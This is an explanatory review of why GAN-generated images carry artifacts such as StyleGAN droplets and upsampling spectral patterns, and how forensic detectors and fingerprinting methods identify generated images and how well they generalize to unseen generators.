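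Shrivastava and colleagues also described how training against a single strong discriminator can create new flaws. The network tended to exaggerate certain image features to get past the discriminator, which produced artifacts. They reduced the problem with a discriminator that judged many small patches separately. In their pictures of hands, training against a discriminator that scored the whole image left unrealistic noise along the edges, while the patch version gave much cleaner results.

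### The droplets in StyleGAN

The first StyleGAN, released by NVIDIA, left a blob resembling a water droplet in most of its images. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) found circular artifacts in nearly all the faces StyleGAN generated. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, called the droplets puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect them.

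They traced the problem to a step called instance normalization. The generator represents an unfinished image as many grids of numbers, called feature maps. Instance normalization rescales each map to a standard average and spread, which destroys any information about how strong the maps are relative to one another.

If a map has 100 values, half of them 1 and half −1, its standard deviation is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged. If the generator doubles all the values, normalization halves them. But if the generator changes a single −1 to 30, the standard deviation rises to about 3.1, and normalization shrinks the difference between the ordinary high and low values from 2 to about 0.6. The generator can therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by adjusting one value.

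Karras and colleagues proposed that the droplet was such a spike. It appeared in the feature maps once they reached 64 by 64 values and grew stronger at higher resolutions, even in images where the final droplet was hard to see. When the researchers removed the normalization step, the droplets disappeared. Their permanent fix was to rescale by the spread expected from the network's weights instead of the spread measured in the actual map. A spike then has no effect on the scaling, so the generator gains nothing from making one. The FID barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39, although the fix removed a visible flaw from most of the images.

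In perhaps one image in a thousand, the original StyleGAN failed to form a droplet, and the whole image came out badly corrupted. The generator depended on the droplet, so a small change to its weights that weakened the droplet would probably have damaged the rest of the face, and the discriminator would have penalized that damage more heavily than the droplet itself. This makes the droplet the best example of a flaw that is hard to remove, though this assumes that the discriminator could detect it. Comparing the discriminator's scores for matched faces with and without droplets would test that assumption.

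While developing StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues noticed that its images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels lacked the finest detail and looked like sharpened versions of images half that size. They doubled the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers, after which the finest layers contributed more to the image and the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84. Since they enlarged both networks, it isn't clear whether the generator had lacked the capacity to produce the detail or the discriminator had lacked the capacity to detect its absence.

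### How upsampling leaves a periodic pattern

The flaws that helped detectors most were less visible. A generator builds an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of values, usually doubling its width and height each time. Each doubling creates gaps between the existing values, which the generator can fill with zeros, copies of the nearest value or averages of the neighbours. A learned filter then replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it.

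Consider a repeating row of four values: 6, 4, 2, 4. Its average is 4, it contains one slow swing with a strength of 1, and it has no variation at its highest frequency. Doubling its length gives these results:

| Method | New row | Frequency 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert zeros | 6, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Copy the nearest value | 6, 6, 4, 4, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
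| Average the neighbours | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Frequency 0 is the average, and frequency 4 alternates at every step. Inserting zeros copies the coarse half of the spectrum, mirrored, into the fine half. This makes frequency 4 as strong as frequency 0, whereas in a photograph the finest frequencies are by far the weakest. The other two methods suppress most of the copy but leave the row with little fine detail.

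The learned filter can remove the copy. With weights of ½, 1 and ½, it turns the row with inserted zeros into exactly the averaged row. But on real images it has to correct the whole upper half of the spectrum without blurring the picture. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) studied this with a network that restored images that had been shrunk to half size. Neither one nor three layers of 3 by 3 filters could correct the spectrum, even with an extra penalty for spectral errors. Three layers of 5 by 5 filters could remove most of the distortion with that penalty.

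Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, had described the same problem in terms of overlap. When a generator inserts zeros and then applies a filter, each original value contributes to a small patch of the larger image. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, some pixels in a row fall within twice as many patches as others. In two dimensions, the factor is four. This uneven overlap produces a checkerboard pattern, which is most noticeable in strong colours.

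The checkerboard pattern appeared in the output of generators with random weights, before any training. When Odena and colleagues switched to copying the nearest value and then filtering, the pattern disappeared both before and after training. Adversarial training therefore did not create the pattern in these generators, but failed to remove it.

Images without a visible checkerboard can still have an abnormal frequency spectrum. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* found grid-like patterns in the average spectra of dog pictures from four GAN designs, including some that did not insert zeros when upsampling. To test the cause, its researchers trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. The patterns became weaker as the method changed from copying the nearest value to smoother upsampling. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies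 in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reported a broader mismatch. In photographs, the strength of the frequency components keeps falling towards the highest frequencies, but in the generated images it stayed roughly constant there.

### Is the generator or the discriminator responsible?

These experiments show where the patterns come from, but the discriminator is supposed to make the generator correct them. Researchers disagreed about why it didn't.

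Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, attributed generators' errors at high frequencies to the discriminator. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proved the cryptographic result.) They took 1,000 photographs, strengthened or weakened different bands of high frequencies, and recorded the average score from StyleGAN's discriminator. The score hardly changed unless they altered a wide range of frequencies. A generator trained against such a discriminator therefore receives little training signal to reproduce high frequencies accurately.

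They attributed this to downsampling, the steps by which a discriminator reduces a large image to a single score. Take the alternating row 104, 96, 104, 96. If the discriminator averages neighbouring pairs, it gets 100, 100, and the alternation is gone. If it keeps every second value, it gets 104, 104, so the alternation looks like a slightly brighter flat area. In both cases, later layers can't recover the fine pattern. In a toy test, a standard GAN failed to reproduce a 16 by 16 checkerboard, even though it was the only image in its training data.

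A discriminator can introduce flaws as well as fail to correct them. Odena and colleagues found that a discriminator whose first layer skipped every second position could cause checkerboard artifacts even when the generator had no tendency to produce them. Tracing the loss back through such a layer gives some pixels much larger corrections than their neighbours, and the generator learns to reproduce the resulting grid. When the first layer skipped no positions, the artifacts were very mild.

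Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, challenged the view that spectral flaws are inherent in these generators. In 39 experiments, they trained three GANs with the same architecture but different losses, and varied only the last upsampling step in each. Every generator that inserted zeros at that step showed the excess at high frequencies. Of the 24 that used copying or averaging, 22 avoided it. Image quality, measured by FID, was about the same throughout.

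All these experiments used the same discriminator architecture. If the discriminator had strongly penalized errors at high frequencies, the generators should have ended up with similar spectra whichever upsampling step they used. Instead, their spectra depended on that step. Chandrasegaran and colleagues noted that the training objective does not directly reward the filters for matching the spectrum of real images. Their result shows that developers can avoid this flaw, but it also suggests that ordinary GAN training does little to prevent it.

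They then tested the classifier from *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies*, which uses only a few numbers describing the high-frequency end of the spectrum. After training on images from the unmodified GANs, it failed to catch images from the modified ones. This is a failure of detector generalization, since the classifier had never trained on the modified GANs' images. The result also concerns only one narrow clue, and a detector that examines the whole image might have found other traces that the change in upsampling did not remove.

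### Testing each network separately

In full GAN training, either network could cause a bad spectrum, so Schwarz and colleagues tested each one separately in 2021. They used small versions of the ProGAN networks and two kinds of image, ordinary faces and artificial textures. The textures had two equally strong peaks in their spectra, at about one tenth and about four fifths of the highest possible frequency. In photographs, high frequencies are nearly always faint, so it is hard to tell whether a network handles them poorly because they are high or because they are faint. The textures separate these explanations because their high-frequency peak is as strong as their low-frequency one.

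The researchers tested the generator without the discriminator. They paired ten images with ten lists of random numbers and trained the generator to reproduce each image from its list, penalizing the squared error at every pixel. Because this training specified the correct value of every pixel, any remaining errors came from the generator's own structure or from the penalty.

Generators that averaged neighbours learned the low peak first and never matched the high one well. Those that copied the nearest value eventually matched it. Generators that inserted zeros learned both peaks at about the same speed but produced too much signal at the highest frequency.

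The excess could persist because it adds very little to the pixel penalty. Apart from a constant factor, the sum of squared pixel errors equals the sum of squared errors in the spectrum. Say an image has a strength of 100 at a coarse frequency and 0.1 at a fine one. A 5% error at the coarse frequency adds 25 to the total, while doubling the fine one adds only 0.01. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling would count about 200 times as much as the 5% error. When Schwarz and colleagues added a penalty on the logarithm of the spectrum, the generators that inserted zeros learned to remove the excess, which showed that their filters had already been capable of removing it.

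To test the discriminator without a generator, the researchers started with ten adjustable images and changed their pixels directly, following the discriminator's gradients as it trained. The pixels could take any value, so a persistent error pointed to poor guidance from the discriminator.

On the textures, the low and high peaks improved at about the same pace with every kind of downsampling. The discriminator could detect high frequencies when they were strong, but it struggled with weak frequencies anywhere in the spectrum. On photographs, this looks like a problem with high frequencies because those are the faint ones. Chen and colleagues had altered the spectra of ordinary photographs, so their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. They found that only changes over a wide band affected the score, which fits the idea that narrower changes were too faint.

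But they were right that downsampling does damage. In Schwarz and colleagues' test, every discriminator with downsampling left artifacts in the reconstructed images. A simple network without it did better on faces, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.1 against 25.5 for the best alternative (the ratio measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better). The discriminator is therefore weak both because faint signals have little effect on its score and because downsampling corrupts some of the guidance it gives.

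### Adding a discriminator for the spectrum

If the ordinary discriminator misses faint spectral errors, developers can add a measure of them to the training. Durall and colleagues penalized the generator directly for deviating from the average spectrum of real images, and also gave it larger filters. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the spectrum and averaged its score with the discriminator's. The classifier discards so much of the image that its gradients made the results worse, so they did not backpropagate through it and used it only to give more weight to images with poor spectra. According to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022), their method lowered StyleGAN's FID from 4.40 to 4.06.

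Schwarz and colleagues compared such remedies and got the largest improvement in the spectrum from a method by Steffen Jung and Margret Keuper. The method adds a second discriminator whose only input is the curve of average strength at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. The generator is trained on gradients from both discriminators, so its images have to pass both.

To measure the effect, Schwarz and colleagues trained a fresh classifier to separate real from generated images using numbers fitted to the top quarter of the spectrum. For a small ProGAN trained on pictures of cats, the second discriminator lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 62%, while Chen and colleagues' reweighting lowered it only to 77%. Even with the second discriminator, accuracy depended on the upsampling method. It was about 77% when the generator inserted zeros, but only 62% when it copied or averaged.

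They then added the second discriminator to finished StyleGAN2 models and trained them further:

| Images | Classifier accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |

The dog images became much harder to detect from their spectra, but their FID rose by more than half. The generator had corrected the spectrum mainly by changing the backgrounds, which made the images look worse. The face images kept most of their quality, but the classifier still detected nearly all of them.

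This drawback may arise because very different images can have the same average curve, so a discriminator that gets only the curve can push the generator toward a better spectrum without guiding it toward a realistic image with that spectrum. When Schwarz and colleagues returned to their test without a generator and supplied the full two-dimensional spectrum instead of the curve, the reconstructed faces became far more accurate. But this required a network connected to every value in the spectrum, which is practical only for small images. A version that could handle larger images used downsampling again and lost the advantage.

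StyleGAN2's spectrum is also hard to explain by upsampling alone. Its generator averages neighbouring values, which should leave too little high-frequency content, yet its images have a peak at the very highest frequencies. The peak's apparent size depends partly on the averaging method. Jung and Keuper took the logarithm of each image's spectrum before averaging, which gives less weight to a few images with very strong peaks. Schwarz and colleagues averaged first, and found the peak significant only in this order.

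Each accuracy figure comes from about 200 test images, so one near 90% could easily be off by two points in either direction. A low accuracy can also make a spectrum seem more realistic than it is. In an extra experiment with another GAN, two remedies gave almost the same accuracy, 58% and 59%, although one had clearly matched the spectrum better. The additional StyleGAN2 training ended after the discriminator had processed 2.5 million images, compared with 25 million in the original training on faces, and a longer run might have corrected more.

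The spectral classifier was a held-out detector, but it used almost the same information as the second discriminator, so it should have been unusually easy to fool. It still classified 94% of the face images correctly. However, the faces still had the peak at the highest frequency, so the generator had probably not learned to fool the second discriminator either. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that learning to fool one detector fails to transfer to the other.

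## Tests of finished GANs by detectors they never met

Schwarz and colleagues built their spectral classifier to measure a flaw they were trying to repair. From 2018 on, forensic researchers instead took finished generators, most of them released by other groups, and looked for any clue that an image was generated.

Detectors did well from the start on the kinds of fakes they had trained on. *Detection of GAN-generated fake images over social networks* (Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2018) tested several detectors on 36,302 images. The fakes came from image-to-image translation, in which a GAN alters a picture, for example by turning a horse into a zebra. Accuracy reached 95%, but after compression like that used by social networks, only the neural-network detectors remained accurate, at up to 89%.

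### How to extract a fingerprint

Every digital camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern in its photographs because of small imperfections in manufacturing, and examiners use this pattern to match a photograph to a camera. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the same method to generators. They passed each generated image X through a noise filter f, which keeps the scene and discards most of the fine variation, and subtracted the result from the original:

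R = X − f(X)

They treated this residual R as the sum of a fingerprint F, which is the same in every image from one generator, and a random remainder W. Averaging many residuals shrinks W and leaves F. Suppose the fingerprint raises a pixel by 1 brightness level, while the remainder varies by about 10 levels from image to image. In a single image, the remainder would hide the fingerprint. Averaging over 512 images reduces the remainder by a factor of √512, to about 0.44 levels, while the fingerprint stays at 1.

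The researchers traced a new image by extracting its residual and correlating it with each stored fingerprint. Their main test had 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, five settings of StarGAN and two Nikon cameras. They estimated each fingerprint from 512 images and assigned 488 others to the closest match. The method identified the right source 90.3% of the time, and 90.1% after light JPEG compression. Most of the confusion was between two StarGAN settings, "male" and "smiling", which run on the same generator weights.

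Generators with the same architecture had weakly correlated fingerprints, but the method could still tell the generators apart. However, it needs a sample from a generator before it can recognize that generator's images. Liu (2020) pointed out in *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild* that the method cannot flag fakes from a GAN that nobody has fingerprinted.

### Ten ProGANs that differ only in their random seed

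Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the averaging method with a neural network trained to identify the source of an image. When the possible sources were photographs and four GAN designs, the network correctly identified the source of 99.43% of face images, compared with 86.61% for the averaging method.

They then made the sources more and more alike. They trained several ProGANs on overlapping collections of photographs, some of which differed in a single image, and accuracy stayed at 99.50%. Finally, they trained ten ProGANs on identical photographs and changed only the seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The network still identified the source of 99.14% of the faces and 97.04% of a set of bedroom pictures. As a check, they trained two ProGANs with the same seed, and accuracy on that pair fell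 to chance level.

This result limits how well the ten generators can have learned the real distribution. If the 11 sources (the ten ProGANs and the photographs) supplied equal numbers of test images, the classifier's error rate of 0.86% over all faces means that it got at most 9.5% of any one source's images wrong, even if every error fell on that source. For any two sources A and B, it is therefore at least 90 percentage points more likely to answer A for an image from A than for one from B. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between A and B is then at least 0.9. If two of the ProGANs had both matched the photographs, the distance between those two would have been zero. Differences in how the researchers prepared real and generated files might account for some of the distance from the photographs, but they could hardly separate one ProGAN from another.

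Yu and colleagues attributed the fingerprints to the training process, which settles on different weights from each random start. The fingerprints extended beyond visible flaws, since accuracy was 99.93% on the tenth of the generated images that most resembled photographs. They also extended beyond fine detail, since a network retrained on faces shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels still identified the source 67% of the time. But they were easy to disturb. Added noise or JPEG compression reduced the original network's accuracy to about 9%, the rate expected from guessing among 11 sources. Further training on noisy or compressed images raised it to 93% and 88% respectively.

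The seed, the architecture and the training photographs all influence a GAN's fingerprint. *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (2021) found that architecture has the most influence. Developers can also use the training photographs to add a fingerprint deliberately. According to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026), Yu and others embedded artificial fingerprints in the training images in 2021, and the finished generators reproduced them.

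### One detector and eleven generators

Fingerprints help identify known generators, but a detector in use will also receive images from unknown ones. In 2019, the prospects for detecting those images looked poor. *On the generalization of GAN image forensics* (2019) blurred training images or added noise to them so that a detector would learn more general clues, but reported only a small improvement.

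Wang and colleagues got much further with their ProGAN-trained detector. The classifier, ResNet-50, had already learned to recognize objects. Its training set held 720,000 images, half of them real and half from 20 ProGANs, each of which made one category of picture, such as cats or buses. Besides GANs, the 11 test generators included:

- CRN and IMLE, which turn a map of labelled regions into a street scene
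- SITD, which brightens photographs taken in the dark
- SAN, a super-resolution network, which enlarges small photographs
- DeepFake, a face-swapping program

In one version, they blurred each training image with probability one half and, independently, compressed it as a JPEG with probability one half. They left the test images unchanged. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, later repeated the experiment with their own code. The table gives average precision in per cent.

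| Test generator | Type | Plain training | Blur and JPEG | Blur and JPEG, Frank and Holz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | GAN (used in training) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| CycleGAN | GAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 94.8 |
| StarGAN | GAN | 100 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| GauGAN | GAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| CRN | No discriminator | 93.5 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
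| IMLE | No discriminator | 90.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| SITD | Low-light photographs | 96.2 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| SAN | Super-resolution | 93.6 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| DeepFake | Face swaps | 98.2 | 66.3 | 73.0 |

Blur and compression destroy some of the finest detail, so a detector trained on damaged images has to find clues that survive. Those clues evidently carried over better to most other GANs, but worse to SAN, whose output differs from a real photograph only at high frequencies. Face swaps are unusual because the program blends the generated face into a real picture and then compresses the result. Wang and colleagues could not explain why training with blur and compression lowered accuracy on them. When they blurred only a tenth of the training images and compressed only a tenth, the detector kept most of the gain on other GANs and avoided most of the loss on face swaps, with 84.5% on BigGAN and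 89.0% on face swaps.

Wang and colleagues had already written up their work for the first time when NVIDIA released StyleGAN2. They tested that last version of the detector, unchanged, on StyleGAN2 images, and the detector scored 99.1%. StyleGAN2's developers had removed the droplets and redesigned much of the generator, but the traces the detector relied on were still there.

The plainest detector scored only 72.2% on BigGAN's images because it generalized poorly to them. When Wang and colleagues trained another detector on BigGAN's own images, it ranked new ones perfectly.

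Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. A detector trained on 72,000 images from two of the 20 categories had a mean AP of 81.3% over the 11 generators, while one trained on the same number of images from all 20 categories had a mean AP of 87.8%.

Wang and colleagues sorted each generator's images by how fake the detector scored them, to check whether it was simply picking out poor images. For BigGAN and StarGAN, the highest-scoring images tended to have more visible flaws. For the other generators, they noticed little connection between score and quality. A generator can therefore produce much better-looking images and remain just as easy to detect. The detector also cannot have relied only on the periodic patterns that upsampling leaves, because the only fake images it trained on came from ProGAN, and their average spectrum contained relatively few of those patterns.

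The replication confirmed the main trends. The scores for SITD, SAN and face swaps varied by several points between runs of the same code, so small differences in those rows mean little. Frank and Holz also trained detectors on just two categories, cats and horses, using images from either ProGAN or StyleGAN2. With blur and JPEG, the ProGAN version averaged 87.6% and the StyleGAN2 version 74.2%. They suspected that the ProGAN version did better because ProGAN, released in 2018, had more in common with the mostly older generators in the test, and they warned that developers might have to keep updating their training data. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) later found that ProGAN-trained networks of this kind did much worse on images from diffusion models.

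### Thresholds, compression and resizing

Wang and colleagues' detector was less accurate than these AP figures might suggest. With the threshold learned in training, it labelled 70.2% of the BigGAN test set correctly. The best possible threshold for that set would have given 81.1%. For face swaps the figures were 53.5% and 80.7%. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) explains that choosing a threshold is difficult in practice because the right one varies widely from one GAN to another, and the user doesn't know which GAN, if any, made the picture.

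In *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021), Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues compared seven detectors under stricter conditions. They trained all of them on Wang and colleagues' ProGAN data and tested them on about 39,000 generated images, nearly all from other GANs. Several detectors were good at ranking generated images as more likely to be fake than photographs. But when the researchers set thresholds that wrongly flagged only 1% or 5% of photographs, most of the detectors missed many fakes. At the 5% setting, Wang and colleagues' method caught only 45.2% of BigGAN images.

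Resizing did more damage. Gragnaniello and colleagues called the effect of halving an image's width and height "catastrophic", although detectors trained on blurred and compressed images held up fairly well under milder changes. Wang and colleagues had found a smaller loss. On 2,000 faces from a public website, half of them made by StyleGAN, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 74.9% when they shrank the pictures first. These losses are compatible with the finding that fingerprints survived at 8 by 8 pixels, because Yu and colleagues retrained their network on shrunken images from the same ten generators. The traces left in a small image may be enough to identify a generator the network trained on, but useless to a detector that learned other clues from a different generator.

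One change to the detector recovered much of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 normally reduces the resolution of an image in its first layers. Gragnaniello and colleagues removed that early step, still trained only on ProGAN, and left the threshold at one half:

| Test generator | Standard ResNet-50 | No early downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 75.9% | 93.7% |
| StyleGAN2 | 71.5% | 92.2% |
| BigGAN | 59.2% | 93.5% |
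| RelGAN | 63.6% | 92.8% |

Discriminators also reduce the resolution, and the experiments inside GAN training showed that this corrupts the feedback they give the generator on fine detail. A held-out detector that keeps the full resolution avoids this problem, and it detected more than 90% of these images without training on images from any of the generators.

The same design trained on 23 StyleGAN2 models did even better on most GANs, with 96.5% accuracy on CycleGAN. Frank and Holz's StyleGAN2 detector had scored only 57.0% AP on CycleGAN, so their poor result may be due more to the narrow choice of cats and horses, or to the early downsampling, than to StyleGAN2 itself.

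Even a very accurate detector offers limited protection against a forger who needs only one image. Wang and colleagues noted that a forger can generate many images and keep one that passes. If a detector catches 95% of a generator's output, about one image in 20 will get past it.

### Generators trained without a discriminator

CRN and IMLE are useful for studying where the shared traces come from because neither was trained with a discriminator. They were trained with a perceptual loss, which penalizes differences between a generated image and a real one in the features of a network already trained to recognize objects. The ProGAN-trained detector still scored about 99% on both, higher than it scored on BigGAN.

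The simplest explanation is that all 11 generators share architectural features, repeated upsampling and filtering, which could leave similar traces however the network was trained. Adversarial training would then neither cause the traces nor be able to remove them. *Self-supervised GAN Detector* (2021) offers some support. It describes a detector, trained only on real photographs of horses, that identified images from unseen GANs more accurately than detectors trained on ProGAN's output. At least some useful clues can therefore be learned without GAN images.

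But the results for CRN and IMLE depend heavily on the detector's training. When Wang and colleagues used blur without JPEG compression, the scores fell to 66.6% and 66.7%. Frank and Holz trained an older classifier, VGG-11, without blur or compression. It scored 96.6% on StyleGAN and 100% on StarGAN but only 56.8% on both CRN and IMLE, barely better than chance. With JPEG compression in training, the same classifier reached 98.8% and 99.1%. ProGAN's images evidently contain some traces that other GANs share but CRN and IMLE lack, and some that all these generators share. Training with compression seems to make the classifier rely more on the traces they all share. The CRN and IMLE results are not fully independent, since both tests used the same real images, taken from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*.

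Wang and colleagues reported a more direct test in an appendix. For each of 44,000 real photographs, they trained a fresh copy of ProGAN's generator to reproduce that photograph as exactly as possible, penalizing only the error at each pixel and using no discriminator. They then trained a detector to separate the reproductions from the originals. If ProGAN's architecture alone produced the traces that detectors pick up, this detector should have recognized ProGAN's ordinary output.

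It mostly failed, with an AP of 62.0%. It did worse on StyleGAN (52.3%) and GauGAN (49.0%), but very well on StarGAN (100%), CRN (98.2%), SAN (93.1%) and SITD (92.8%). On IMLE it scored 38.6%, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that different methods share low-level artifacts, but that these may not be enough for a general detector.

Much of what exposes a ProGAN image may arise when the network learns to generate new pictures, with the architecture contributing only part of it. Alternatively, the copies may have had a flaw of their own, such as missing fine detail, that made them so easy to tell from the originals that the detector never had to learn anything else. The high score on SAN fits this second explanation, because enlarged photographs differ from real ones in their fine detail. The seed experiment shows that a generator's full fingerprint depends on more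 than its architecture, since all ten ProGANs had the same architecture.

So adversarial training is not needed to produce the traces that ProGAN shares with CRN and IMLE, and it did not remove them from ProGAN's images. It is still unclear whether adversarial training also adds traces of its own. A more controlled experiment would train one generator design twice on the same photographs, once against a discriminator and once with a perceptual loss, then test both sets of images with the same detectors.

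### Would a generator that won its game escape detection?

Wang and colleagues argued that the images were so easy to detect because no GAN of the time had been trained all the way to equilibrium, so the generator never won against its discriminator. They warned that if this changed, generated images would suddenly become completely indistinguishable from real ones.

That is true only of the ideal game. A generator that repeated one of Arora and colleagues' finite lists would also fool its discriminator, but a larger detector could catch it. The explanation also doesn't account for CRN and IMLE, which were trained without a discriminator and were just as easy to catch.

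There is some direct support, though, for the claim that generators were still losing to their own discriminators. In *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images*, Goebel, Mohammed and colleagues (2020) trained a CycleGAN to translate between maps and satellite photographs. Its discriminator's accuracy averaged 80.4% over the last 50 passes through the training data. Outside detectors often exceed 99% on CycleGAN images when trained on the same type of data.

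This is one of the few comparisons, on the same kind of generator, between the discriminator used in training and detectors the generator never met. The generator fooled its discriminator in about a fifth of decisions, and almost none of that success carried over to the outside detectors. But Goebel and colleagues described it as a quick test, and they took the 99% figure from other people's experiments. The comparison also favours the outside detectors, because they train on a finished generator, while a discriminator has to keep up with one that is still changing. This generator also hadn't learned to fool its discriminator reliably, so the result doesn't show how well outside detectors would catch one that had.

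### A discriminator as a detector of other GANs

Yu and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a discriminator learns what generated images have in common, which would let developers reuse it after training to detect other generators' output. Each discriminator learns a boundary between real images and those of its own generator, using features it developed for that purpose, and nothing in its training ties those features to the flaws of any other generator.

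The few tests have been discouraging. Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators*, trained GANs with several discriminator designs and used the discriminators to detect manipulated videos. The discriminators performed poorly on videos from unknown sources, even when the researchers combined several.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, reported a better result for still images. They trained a small ProGAN on 64-by-64-pixel celebrity portraits and tested its discriminator on nine collections of fakes from other methods. Its accuracy was 78% on StarGAN and 68.7% on average, higher than that of any of the six ready-made detectors they compared it with. It did about as well when they replaced the real portraits in the test with photographs from a second collection.

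With a third collection of real photographs, however, average accuracy dropped to 52.7%, close to chance. The fakes were the same in every test, so the discriminator must have misjudged many more of the real photographs. It had seen only celebrity portraits as examples of real images, so it may have learned to recognize that kind of portrait as much as the flaws of generated faces.

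## What happens when outside detectors are added to training

Forensic researchers tested generators that had already been trained. Other researchers changed the training by giving the generator several detectors to fool or by borrowing detectors from elsewhere. They then scored the images with a detector they had left out of training, so their results test whether a generator that learns to fool some detectors also fools others.

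### Several discriminators at once

Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, trained one generator against up to five discriminators. Each discriminator trains independently and reaches its own value V of the usual objective. The generator then tries to lower a weighted average of these values, in which discriminator i has the weight

w_i = e^(λV_i) / (e^(λV_1) + … + e^(λV_N))

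The number λ controls how much the strongest discriminator counts. Suppose two discriminators reach values of −0.3 and −0.9. The first is the better detector because its value is closer to zero. Both count equally at λ = 0, but the first gets 65% of the weight at λ = 1 and 99.8% at λ = 10. In one version, the generator adjusts λ itself and gets a small reward for raising it.

Discriminators with the same design could easily end up with the same blind spots. So Durugkar and colleagues varied the discriminators' sizes, randomly switched off a different proportion of units in each one during training, and gave each one a different part of every batch.

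Extra discriminators also help with the weak gradients of early training. A generator trained on the average of their feedback still gets a useful gradient as long as one of them cannot clearly separate real samples from generated ones. On handwritten digits, training with five discriminators stabilized in about half as many rounds.

The gain in quality was modest. Since FID did not yet exist, Durugkar and colleagues used the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier confidently recognizes an object in each image and finds many kinds of object across the set. On CIFAR-10 the score was 5.74 with one discriminator and 5.96 to 6.00 with five. With two it ranged from 5.54 to 5.88, so a second discriminator didn't reliably help.

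They also compared finished GANs by swapping their discriminators, so that each generator was tested against detectors it had not trained against. On CIFAR-10, all the generators trained against five discriminators beat the one trained against a single discriminator. But on handwritten digits, the generator that always trained against the strongest discriminator did worse than one from an ordinary GAN.

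Discriminators tend to generalize badly to images from other GANs, so a generator could do well against the held-out discriminators in the CIFAR-10 test simply because they had not been trained on flaws like its own. The result therefore may not show that learning to fool some discriminators helps a generator fool others, though it appears to.

### Discriminators built on pretrained networks

Discriminators that all start from scratch on the same photographs may still learn similar features. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, started instead from a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Their method has five steps:

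1. Pass real and generated images through the pretrained network, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Record its intermediate values, or features, at four depths, from a grid of 64 by 64 positions down to one of 8 by 8.
3. Mix these features using fixed random weights, so that the discriminators can't rely on a few prominent ones.
4. Score the mixed features at each depth with a separate small discriminator.
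5. Add up the four losses and trace the total back through the pretrained network to the generator.

The mixing was essential. In a test on photographs of churches, using four discriminators instead of an ordinary one raised the FID by 15% without mixing and lowered it by 76% with mixing.

Training also became much faster. StyleGAN2 processed 88 million images, counting repeats, to reach an FID of 3.39 on the churches. Projected GAN reached 3.18 after 1.1 million images, which took less than three hours instead of five days, and eventually got down to 1.59.

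Sauer and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, this training makes the generated distribution match the real one in the features that the discriminators receive. The training does not push the generator to correct errors that those features leave out. Some of the generated animal pictures showed a convincing head floating on a blurred or bland background. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the pretrained classifier was the cause, since networks of this kind lose little accuracy when someone removes the background from a photograph.

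Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, kept the ordinary discriminator and added up to three pretrained ones. They chose these from eight networks trained on tasks such as classifying objects, matching pictures with captions, and outlining the parts of a face. After training StyleGAN2 in the usual way, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's features to find which network best separated real images from the generator's current output. They turned that network into an additional discriminator, trained for a while, and repeated the search among the remaining networks.

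| Training photographs | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 faces | 19.57 | 10.58 |
| 1,000 cats | 41.14 | 12.19 |
| Full set of cats | 6.86 | 3.98 |
| Full set of churches | 4.28 | 1.72 |
| Full set of faces | 2.98 | 3.01 |

Part of the gain on small collections came from less memorization. The pretrained discriminators were better than the ordinary one at recognizing real photographs they had not trained on. On the full set of faces, where memorization is less of a problem, the FID did not improve.

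### Was FID really held out?

Both groups kept Inception, the network behind FID, out of their discriminators, so the generator never received a gradient from it. This made FID a kind of held-out detector, though it scores a whole collection of images instead of a single one.

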